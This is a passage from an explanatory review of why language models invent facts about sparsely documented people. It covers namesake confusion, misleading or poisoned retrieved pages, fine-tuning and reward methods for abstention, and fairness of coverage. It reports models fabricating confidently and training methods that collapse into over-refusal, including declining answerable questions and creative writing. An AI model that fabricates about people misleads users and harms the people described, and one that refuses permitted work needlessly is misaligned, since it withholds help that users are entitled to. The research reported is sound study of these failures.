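Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported details. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims on the research questions that had a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to papers that are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model can then see a paper's title but not its findings. Something similar could happen when a person's name appears in a search result but the useful page is behind a login.

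In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and papers with real but little-known ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and gave more false answers when it was real. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same weakness with Andrej Karpathy's papers. The result also suggests that a model allowed to decide when to search may not do so when a name is half-familiar.

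### Several people with one name

The best measurements of confusion between namesakes come from tests of older models. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave each model the five passages that a search returned for a name and asked for a biography. Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models using the ordinary FActScore, which doesn't distinguish between namesakes, and a stricter version. The stricter version groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person and checks them all against a single person's Wikipedia page.

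| Model | Ordinary score | Stricter score | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98% | 92% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 92% | 83% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 78% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always seemed to describe one person, but they included details about 1.7 people on average. One model's biography of John Hemming began with the British explorer, then gave a second John Hemming's school and a third's physics degree. Citations wouldn't have exposed the error, since each could lead to a real page that supported its sentence.

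Models didn't reliably choose the most famous person, either. When a biography covered only one of several people in the search results, that person's Wikipedia page was the most viewed only about half the time.

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested models on direct questions about shared names, including names of places and organisations. One question asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B combined them into one senator with terms a century apart. GPT-3.5 gave only Felix's dates, without saying which Grundy it meant. GPT-4 listed both men with the right dates, but gave complete answers to only about 38% of the questions. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised that to 58%.

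The models handled a single relevant document fairly well, scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards matching each answer to the right entity. When they received documents about several namesakes, none scored above 0.5. Ordinary search also missed some namesakes, so the models couldn't warn users about them. The questions had about three correct answers each, but the top five search results contained only 1.2 of the relevant documents on average.

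A system needs details such as dates, relatives and places to tell apart people who share a name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested this on historical records from the Mongol world, including five cases in which two people had exactly the same name. All five models failed every case when given only the names. With evidence from the sources, one model resolved four cases and abstained on the fifth. Five cases are very few, but the reason for the failure is general, since comparing spellings cannot separate two identical names.

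Context can also mislead. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) asked two Claude models whether 372 pairs of similar author names in transport research belonged to the same person. The pairs were deliberately hard cases, with the same surname and first initial and at least two co-authors in common. The models agreed on 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident that seven pairs were matches, but one of those seven wrongly joined Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who apparently worked in the same circle. Private individuals pose a similar problem, because relatives and colleagues can share a surname, a town and an employer.

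Sometimes the source has merged the records of people who share a name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) looked at four computer systems researchers who seemed to be heavily cited but whom language models barely recognised. For three of them, the catalogue OpenAlex had credited the researcher with the work of namesakes in fields such as chemistry and medicine. A model that copied those records accurately would still credit the researcher with other people's work.

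A system can check for namesakes before it collects any material. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers an expert's public writing, runs one web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person; if no user is present, the program stops. This is sensible, but a single search is likely to find the well-known people with a given name, and it might miss that two local electricians are both called Piotr Lis.

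### When the pages lack the fact

A search may find text about the right person that doesn't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, though a careless reader might think it answers it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a weekend train from Paris to Marseille, which implies that he lives in France.

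The documents supplied to a model are often insufficient to answer the question, as they were 55% of the time in one standard set of questions that require combining several facts. Yet models declined to answer less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop was appropriate, because the documents contained the answers to some of the questions. But every model also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident.

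When the text was insufficient, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, mostly from memory, so the researchers don't recommend declining every time. Instead, they combined a sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, and let the system answer only when the combined score was above a chosen threshold. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. The case for declining is much stronger with a sparsely documented person, because the model remembers little about them. If the pages don't state where Piotr Lis went to school, an answer is almost certainly a guess.

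### When the only page is wrong

The definition of sufficient text doesn't require the text to be true. A page that gives the wrong birthplace still counts as sufficient, and a model that checks only for sufficiency will repeat the error.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing evidence with false evidence. Setiawan took Wikipedia passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, for example changing the singer Tami Lynn to "Anne Archer". Each model received the edited passage with four others that didn't contain the answer, so nothing in the text contradicted the error. Looking up someone with only one page about them is similar, though the questions weren't specifically about obscure people.

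The three models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and were instructed to abstain if the text was insufficient. When no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 3% of the time. When one passage contained a false answer, they answered 42% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Only 3% gave the correct answer. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

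The low rate for missing evidence looks better than what Joren and colleagues found, possibly because Setiawan's models had to mark every reply as an answer or an abstention, which made declining an explicit option. Larger models might also detect more false passages, but no model can detect a false birthplace from a page alone if the page contains no sign of the error.

Setiawan also tried having the model abstain when its answer from the passages conflicted with its answer from memory. This reduced answers based on false passages to 13%, but it also discarded many correct answers. It would be a poor safeguard for obscure people, because when the model has no confident answer from memory, the method accepts whatever the page contains. And if the model confidently gives a made-up birthplace from memory, the method also rejects a page with the right one.

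A hostile author can exploit this weakness. Setiawan cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who planted five passages per question in a collection of documents and misled the model more than 90% of the time. A malicious post about a private individual may be the top result because it is the only one, whereas false pages about a celebrity appear among thousands of accurate ones.

### Writing from a person's own records

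More documents about a person should help, but a model can still invent details. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined a book of 366 short daily entries that chatbots had drafted in 2025 as stories from Renze's own life, told in her voice. The chatbots had worked from a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, not from her records. An AI auditor later compared the main scene in each entry with two memoirs, about 353,000 words of writing and talks, and other sources. It could confirm only 12 scenes. The records contradicted 19, and the rest were unverified, so they may be invented or may be real events that nobody recorded.

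Renze then generated entries for 60 of the same days with newer models. With the original inputs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no verified scenes. In another run, GPT-5.4 received excerpts from Renze's records, with instructions to use only supported material and to say when something was unknown. Ten of the 60 scenes were verified. Of the other 50 (83%), 26 placed a real person or setting in a scene that the records didn't support. None of the 60 contradicted the records.

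The improvement is clear, but the 83% isn't a rate of fabrication. The study covers only one person, its author, and an AI model graded the new entries. The model wasn't told which entries had used the records, but it had only excerpts from those records, so it may have missed some support. The format also required a personal story every day, whether or not the excerpts contained a suitable one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plain list of documented facts might get far fewer inventions.

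Retrieval seems to work better when the system is allowed to add nothing. *REVERSUM* (Adak, Meher and colleagues, 2025) used 102 autobiographies and biographies to expand Wikipedia articles of middling quality. For each section of an article, the system finds relevant passages in the book and extracts phrases as evidence. A separate chat session, which sees only the passages and the phrases, checks that the phrases come from the book. The model then writes a summary from the phrases that pass. According to the published breakdown, the system added nothing in about half of the cases, usually because it found no relevant or verifiable material.

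Reviewers judged that 92% of the new text could go into the existing article, compared with 75% for ordinary retrieval. They considered whether the text fitted and was informative, but did not assess whether it was true. An automated check found that the text closely matched the books, but memoirs can be mistaken or self-serving.

The method is also less relevant to obscure people than it first seems. Adak and colleagues use "tail" to describe the quality of the biographies rather than the obscurity of their subjects, who include Jawaharlal Nehru and John Quincy Adams. Few private individuals have a published memoir. Even for the subjects in the study, the automated search returned so many irrelevant books, partly because of shared names, that a person had to check every link by hand.

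### When a search should end without an answer

A failed search should usually lead a model to decline, and the evidence above supports fairly strict rules for people it knows little about:

| What the search finds | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| No page about the person | Decline, without suggesting that the person doesn't exist |
| Several people with the name | Ask which one the user means, or describe each separately |
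| The right person, but not the fact | Report what the pages do contain and decline the rest |
| One page of doubtful reliability | Attribute the claim to the page, or decline if it could harm the person |
| Pages that contradict each other | Give both versions with their sources, or decline if neither is reliable |

The rule about identity should come before the others. Suppose a user asks whether Piotr Lis has a criminal record, and the search finds a conviction for someone with that name. The model should decline to answer unless a date of birth, an address or another detail connects the page to the person the user means, even though the page is relevant, appears to answer the question and may be accurate. A matching name and town may not be enough, since a father and son can share both.

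The more harm an error could do, the more certain the model should be before it answers, as with the penalties for wrong answers in the previous section. Naming the wrong school may cause little trouble, but falsely reporting a criminal conviction can lose someone a job, and false statements in AI search summaries have already led to lawsuits. Strict rules will sometimes make the system withhold a true answer, but it can usually still show the user the page and explain what it couldn't confirm.

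## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar people teach invention or restraint?

Rules for when a model should decline to answer are useful only if the model follows them, and that depends largely on its fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar material can make a model fabricate more or less, depending on the answers in the training examples. In some experiments, models fabricate more after fine-tuning on facts they don't know, while in others they fabricate less after training on questions they can't answer.

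Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the birthplaces of people it has never read about, including the invented Piotr Lis. One version of the data gives his birthplace as "Lublin", and the other gives "I don't know". In the first version, if the birthplaces are spread evenly over 100 cities, the model can do no better than give each city a probability of 1% unless it memorises each person separately. The only pattern all the examples share is that a question about an unfamiliar person's birthplace is answered with a city. In the second version, every example fits the simple rule of declining when the name is unfamiliar.

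### What happens when a model learns facts it didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the harm with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To establish which facts the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each set. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which applied to 36% of the questions. They graded the rest by how often the most likely answer was right: always (24% of all questions), sometimes (23%) or never (17%). In the last group, only sampled answers were ever right.

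They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when it did best on questions outside the training set, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Stopping there avoided nearly all the harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple equation fits the results well:

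accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

When half the facts in a training set are unknown to the model, learning them lowers its accuracy by about four percentage points. The harm also spreads to kinds of fact that the training set left out, so learning where unfamiliar places are can cause errors about who founded a company. A model trained only on unknown facts was 96% accurate on the facts it had known best when training stopped early, but 56% accurate after 50 passes through the training set.

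Gekhman and colleagues also tried both labels from the Piotr Lis example. They took a training set that was half unknown and replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". Their published figures imply these shares of all test questions:

| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
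| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

In the early-stopped model, the new label reduced correct answers by about seven points and wrong answers by about 35. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, the score rises from −14 to +14.

### Imitating the unfamiliar examples

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) helps explain why one label would change answers about people outside the training set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns one blind guess that suits all its unfamiliar training examples, then gives that guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

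Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two training sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, the answers to unfamiliar questions were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

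The researchers fine-tuned models on trivia questions with three different sets of labels. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more often instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, and its refusals didn't depend on familiarity. To teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, the refusals in its training data therefore have to be attached to questions it can't answer.

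Imitation doesn't explain everything that Gekhman and colleagues found, though. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. Without unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

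Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on 10,000 realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 10 points, compared with 2 points for the codes. With a million, the drop was 39 points for the names and at most 4 for the codes. The model knew nothing about any of these places and learned to answer for all of them, so a general habit of guessing can't explain the gap. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about things the model represents in a similar way.

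The two explanations cover different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured facts that the model used to know, while Kang and colleagues studied questions it could never answer, as is usual with obscure people. But teaching a model a birthplace for Piotr Lis might, through interference, damage what it knows about real people with similar Polish names, although the experiment covered only places.

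### Testing, splitting and relabelling

Zhang, Diao and colleagues had already turned the idea into a procedure, refusal-aware tuning, in *R-Tuning* (2023). The pretrained model first answers every question in a training set. Software then sorts the questions by whether the model answered correctly and relabels both groups. Ordinary fine-tuning follows.

The researchers tried two kinds of label. One replaces the answer to a missed question with an expression of uncertainty. The other, their main version, keeps the correct answer and adds "I am unsure" if the model missed the question or "I am sure" if it got it right, so it still trains the model on facts it doesn't know. They made only one pass through the data, which probably limited the harm, but the results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that replacing the answer is safer in longer training.

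Testing each question only once also counts a lucky guess at someone's nationality as knowledge. In an alternative version, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". This version needs no answer key to split the questions, and it generally did slightly better.

With this method, LLaMA 13B declined 98% of questions about made-up concepts, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. But those questions were all unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The researchers scored answerable questions from new subject areas by average precision, which rises when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised the 13B model's score from 64 to 77 but lowered the 7B model's from 78 to 75.

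### Rewarding "I don't know"

Refusal-aware tuning fixes the labels before training starts, and they go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning instead scores the replies that the model gives during training. Kang and colleagues tried this in 2024, and Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, developed it further with a simpler set of rewards:

| Reward scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
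|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues | +2 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |

In TruthRL, the model answers each training question several times. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If a group consists of one refusal and one fabrication, both earn −1 under the accuracy-only scheme, so the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL they earn 0 and −1, so the refusal becomes more likely and the fabrication less likely. When most of a group's replies are right, the average is above zero and a refusal becomes less likely, so no one has to decide in advance which questions the model can answer.

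Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Without search, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. Their version of refusal-aware tuning, which relabelled a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, did worse, with 39.5% wrong answers and 25.8% right.

Changing the reward for declining can also control how often a model declines. In a test with search, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased refusals from 15% to 34% and reduced wrong answers from 27% to 16%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of control across several models.

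Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a reward that gives zero for declining and subtracts points for wrong answers can train a model to decline everything. This can happen if answering every question would lose points on average and the same part of the model controls whether it answers both easy and hard questions. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But if the model answers with probability p, the push from the reward and this pull are both proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull is weak once the model has nearly stopped answering. The average reward rises towards zero as the model declines more questions, which looks like progress.

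Within ten training steps, small models in experiments by Che and colleagues stopped answering questions they could still solve. Training on obscure people makes this failure more likely. If a model gets 15% of such questions right and earns one point for each, answering them all loses points overall when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.18. The researchers propose having the model always answer and report a confidence, c. It earns a reward for being right and a further score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Software then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

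Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, saw a similar collapse with TruthRL's rewards, which often led their models to decline every question. Wei and colleagues report no such collapse, so it may depend on the questions and settings. In KARL, a refusal earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one of the model's replies to the question is right, and +1 if none is. An early stage of training also rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so that the model learns to use what it knows before it learns to refuse.

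This rule could backfire on facts that a model can guess. If each guess at a birthplace has a 5% chance of being right, a model that makes 16 independent guesses has a 56% chance of at least one correct guess, and training then punishes refusals on that question. The chance is only about 4% for birthdays. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a smoother rule that lowers the reward for declining as the model's estimated chance of being right rises.

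### New subjects and new kinds of question

A developer can't train a model on every subject, so the restraint it learns has to carry over to new ones. The restraint learned through TruthRL carried over fairly well to other factual questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, wrong answers fell from 65% to 16% and right ones from 10.5% to 8.2%. The original model had solved 83% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. After TruthRL, it declined only 3% of them, compared with 91% after refusal-aware tuning.

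Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and compared the methods on biomedical questions and on multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Each cell gives the percentages right, wrong and declined:

| Method | Natural Questions (trained on) | Biomedical | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 82 / 18 / 0 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 25 / 18 / 57 | 28 / 7 / 66 | 10 / 2 / 88 |
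| TruthRL | 35 / 12 / 54 | 39 / 4 / 57 | 72 / 10 / 18 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 58 / 10 / 33 | 80 / 11 / 9 |

All three methods carried over in that the models gave fewer wrong answers on every set, but their effect on correct answers varied a great deal. After refusal-aware tuning, the model answered almost no school science questions. TruthRL lowered the share of correct biomedical answers by 17 points, much more than its own researchers' results would suggest, while KARL didn't lower it. However, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, TruthRL scores higher than KARL on Natural Questions because it made fewer errors.

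Other evidence is also mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning and tested it on niche questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition absent from its training data. The model declined unanswerable questions more often and kept its accuracy on answerable ones. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that learned abstention often transfers poorly between subjects and that later fine-tuning can weaken it.

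### From invented names to real and half-known people

Invented names are an attractive source of training examples because a developer can produce any number of them and "I don't know" is always the correct answer. None of these experiments trained a model to decline questions about invented people and then tested it on real private individuals. There is some reason to expect this to work, because for a model, a real person who is absent from the training text is much like an invented one, and Kang and colleagues found that the response a model learns for unfamiliar examples carries over to other unfamiliar questions.

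Training a model to decline questions works less well for people it partly knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* trained Llama 3 8B to refuse using 1,000 questions where it had guessed from general patterns and 1,000 that it had answered correctly. The model learned to decline most new questions where it would have guessed this way, but only 28% of those where its error came from something it associated with the subject. It declined about the same share of questions it used to get right, so the training did not teach it to distinguish these errors from correct answers.

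Training directly on errors from associations didn't help much either, and refusals on new examples reached only 33%. The researchers think the model's internal activity varies too much between these errors for it to learn a common pattern. So a model trained on invented names might learn to decline a question about Piotr Lis but still credit Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. Kang and colleagues say their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves open what happens with partly familiar ones. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites research in which abstention training left models too cautious or still prone to fabricate.

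### Whole biographies

A model asked for a biography may have learned the person's profession but not their school. Declining the whole request would also withhold the facts it has learned, so it has to give those and leave out the rest.

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with +2 for each correct fact in a biography and −3 for each wrong one. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so they trained a reward model, a second network that predicts the score. But if the reward model's training examples include true details about people missing from its pretraining data, it learns to give unfamiliar details high scores, and then rewards the language model for fabrication.

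The solution was to train the reward model on biographies written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Details unfamiliar to the reward model are then mostly wrong in its training examples, so it learns to give them low scores. The average share of true facts in biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a reward model trained on another model's biographies, and 64% with this more cautious reward model. The model fine-tuned with it produced about as many true facts as the others and far fewer false ones, and its answers became vaguer as the subject became less familiar. In a parallel test on plots, the ordinarily fine-tuned model described the title character of *Sam and Friends* as a small yellow dog, while the one trained with the cautious reward model mentioned only short films with puppets.

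Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, achieved a larger change by editing the training answers. They split each answer in a general instruction set into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim, and had the pretrained model answer each question twice. If the model couldn't recall a claim consistently, they removed it. If too little remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal. They then asked Qwen 3 4B for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages:

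| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies declined | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims (approximate) | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| FActScore | 34 | 76 |

The FActScore gain is misleading because this version of the score counts a refusal as fully supported. The 248 biographies the model wrote averaged about 52%. The drop in unsupported claims is still impressive, but the model also made half as many supported ones. Almost all of its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary version invented facts.

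Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of factual claims in the training answers that the model already knew, keeping 302 refusals in every version. The model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies when it knew all of the claims, 13 when it knew half, and 4 when it knew none. The refusals therefore had almost no effect when the other answers still taught the model to state things it didn't know. Removing half of the unknown claims barely helped, so a developer's filter has to be thorough.

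The edited training also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. In a test that mixed questions about invented and real concepts, it declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44%. The published precision figures imply that it also declined about 27% of the answerable ones, up from about 12%. In an instruction-following test, it declined 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing.

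Later training can produce similar restraint without special editing. OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish the model from each training stage, declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies after initial fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferences between answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning.

### Teaching the missing facts instead

Restraint doesn't help a user who needs the answer. A developer could try to teach the model the missing facts, but one fine-tuning example per person is a poor way to do it, because Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning. Badhe and colleagues report that rare facts often need disproportionately more training data than common ones. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further pretraining for new facts, because fine-tuning sets are comparatively small.

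One way to get more text is data augmentation, which here means rewording the same fact many times. Varied wording matters as well as repetition. In the *Physics of Language Models* experiments on invented biographies, models trained on several versions of each biography could answer questions that models trained on a single version mostly couldn't.

Kaplan and colleagues limited the damage to existing knowledge by keeping a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalising the new version when its probabilities strayed from the copy's. The model still learned the new facts almost as well, and its performance on known facts fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15. Combining this method with varied text seems promising, though they didn't test it.

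The approach suits a limited group of people with good records. A company with 1,000 employees could generate 50 passages of 100 words about each, only five million words in total. It can't do this for someone whose school or birthplace nobody has recorded. If the only source is an obituary with the wrong birthplace, training on fifty rewordings will reinforce the error, and the model that rewords it may also invent details.

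## Who bears the errors, and what remedies do they have?

Rewording can't teach a model a fact that nobody wrote down, so the errors that remain after training and search mostly affect people about whom little has been written. Some of these people are private. Others have careers much like those of well-documented people but belong to groups that writers cover less.

### Who gets written about

Wikipedia is both training text for language models and the usual measure of how well known someone is. Eppstein, Lewis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* how Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which academics get a biography. Fellows of major learned societies, chief editors of leading journals and holders of named chairs at major research universities usually qualify. Associate professors usually don't, and assistant professors and postdoctoral researchers almost never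 do unless they have won a major international award. Any judgement of a living person's work also needs a published source independent of the person and their employer, and for many working mathematicians no such source exists.

People without a Wikipedia article can't easily fix that themselves, because Wikipedia strongly discourages autobiographies. Volunteers haven't written all the missing articles either. Only 35,000 to 40,000 people a month made five or more edits in 2023. Eppstein and colleagues note that some fellows of the American Mathematical Society and some winners of major international prizes still have no article.

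Far more of the biographies are also about men than women, partly because so many are about professional athletes. Researchers who study fabrication often use athletes too, because databases record birthplaces for thousands of them. Their results may be a poor guide to how models treat little-known women in other occupations.

Computer scientists and physicists cite one another often, while even very important papers in pure mathematics can have few citations. If a developer used citation counts to decide which researchers a model may discuss, the model would decline questions about many pure mathematicians but answer questions about computer scientists of the same standing.

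### Gaps by region and language

In their survey of long-tail knowledge, Badhe and colleagues report that models accurately recall people, places and events prominent in the Global North, but omit or invent comparable ones from regions with less text online. In CPopQA, a test about holidays that they cite, models ranked American holidays accurately but did substantially worse on culturally important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They also link weak recall of some regions' history to records that archives digitised late or unevenly.

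Models also perform much worse in some languages, including Amharic and Sepedi. One cause is the way software splits text into tokens. Developers usually choose tokens that make common English text short, so a common English word may be a single token, while a word or name in Amharic is split into many. The model then has to learn the name from a longer and less regular sequence.

Such a gap can affect the person who asks or the person described. Someone who asks about Einstein in Sepedi may get a worse answer than someone who asks in English, even though Einstein is well documented. A teacher mentioned only in Sepedi newspapers may be described wrongly when someone asks about them in English. Translating the question could help in the first case but not in the second.

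A person's obscurity also depends on the model. Many of the athletes in Brzezinka's test were famous mainly in Poland. The largest Polish Bielik model described more of them reliably than Google's Gemma did, though Gemma declined to answer more often.

These results concern holidays and athletes, so they may not apply to private individuals. They also do not show that models treat people unequally for any reason other than how well they are documented. To show that, a study would have to compare men and women, or people from different countries, whom the training text mentions equally often.

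### What a model guesses from a name

Rarity explains why a model lacks a fact about someone, but the person's name often determines which wrong answer the model gives. Mallen and colleagues suggested that models answer questions about nationality partly by guessing from the name. Such guesses would be wrong for people whose names suggest a nationality other than their own.

Suppose that, of 100 people with Vietnamese surnames who are all equally rare in the training text, 80 were born in Vietnam and 20 in France. A model that always gives "Vietnam" as the birthplace is right 80% of the time, but all its errors fall on the people born in France. Better documentation would help them, but rarity can't explain why they bear all the errors, because the people born in Vietnam are just as rare in the training text.

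Researchers can use invented names to measure the effect of a name by itself. If a model gives two invented people different birthplaces or occupations when the questions differ only in the name, the difference can't come from how often the training text mentions them. Training experiments like Lu and Zhang's can measure the effect of frequency instead, by keeping the kind of name constant and varying the number of appearances.

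Stereotyped guesses also weaken some safeguards. A developer might let a model answer questions about nationality even for obscure people, because most of its answers are right. That rule would allow all 20 errors in this example. Asking the model twice wouldn't catch them either, since it would give the same answer both times.

### False statements, omission and exposure

A false statement mainly harms the person it describes, who usually isn't the one who asked and may never see the answer. Omission harms people who would have benefited from being mentioned. A conference organiser who asks a model for speakers may get a list of professors with Wikipedia pages and never hear of an assistant professor who has done better work on the subject.

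More documentation can reduce both harms, but it creates a third, the loss of privacy. To tell two people called Piotr Lis apart, a system needs dates of birth, relatives or addresses. A model that correctly states where one of them lives could do more damage than one that invents an address. A Wikipedia article can also be unwelcome. Eppstein and colleagues warn that if a person's notability is in doubt, their biography can carry a banner saying so for years.

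### Equal errors or equal coverage?

The thousand questions from the section on declining, 200 about well-documented people and 800 about sparsely documented ones, show how these aims conflict when the filter that should block the second group missorts 10% of each:

| | Well-documented people | Sparsely documented people |
|---|---|---|
| False statements per question, no filter | 10% | 85% |
| False statements per question, with filter | 9% | 8.5% |
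| Coverage with filter | 90% | 10% |
| Correct answers per question, with filter | 81% | 1.5% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong, with filter | 10% | 85% |

With the filter, a question about a sparsely documented person is slightly less likely to produce a false statement than a question about a well-documented one, so by this measure the inequality is gone. But this is because the model now gives no answer for 90% of the sparsely documented group. When it does answer a question about them, it is wrong as often as before, so a user who relies on the answer is still misled 85% of the time. A developer who published only the second row of the table could nevertheless claim to treat both groups alike.

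The near-equality is also a coincidence. If the filter missorts a share m of each group, the rate of false statements per question is 10% × (1 − m) for well-documented people and 85% × m for the others. The two rates are equal when m is about 10.5%. They are 9.5% and 4.25% when m is 5%, and 8% and 17% when m is 20%.

The argument for equal error starts from the person described. Piotr Lis didn't ask to be the subject of a chatbot's answer, and an invented conviction harms him however useful the chatbot is to others. On this view, a question about him should be no more likely to produce a falsehood than a question about a celebrity. The filter cuts that risk for him by a factor of ten.

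The argument for equal coverage is that if recruiters, journalists and organisers use chatbots to find people, anyone the chatbots never answer questions about loses opportunities. The loss falls more on women, people early in their careers and people from regions with less text online, because less has been written about them. It may also grow if people whom models mention attract more coverage and so appear more often in the next model's training text.

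However, equalising coverage without giving the model new information would produce many more wrong answers. With the filter, the model answers 260 questions, 174 correctly and 86 wrongly. If it instead answered a random 26% of the questions about each group, the total would still be 260, but about 78 answers would be correct and 182 wrong, with 177 of the wrong ones about sparsely documented people. Equal coverage is meant to help this group, but there would be 19 more correct answers about them and 109 more wrong ones. Equal coverage makes sense only if the model can look people up or has better training text.

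Some people would rather have no coverage at all, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner or someone who once appeared in an embarrassing news story. They want a model to reply "I don't know" when asked about them. But obscurity protects a person only if the model declines to answer. If it guesses, an unknown person has false statements made about them without any of the benefits of being known.

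Whether to prioritize avoiding errors or answering more questions depends mostly on the kind of fact. The case for avoiding errors is much stronger for crimes, illnesses and family matters, because a false answer can do great harm and the person gains little from a correct one. People usually want others to find their publications, prizes and professional work, so it is worth spending money on search and better sources to answer more questions about them.

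### Who has taken legal action

Most of the people and companies that have complained formally about fabricated statements are not obscure:

| Case | Who complained | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Radio host, a public figure | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Holmen, Norway | Private individual | Pending before the Irish regulator |
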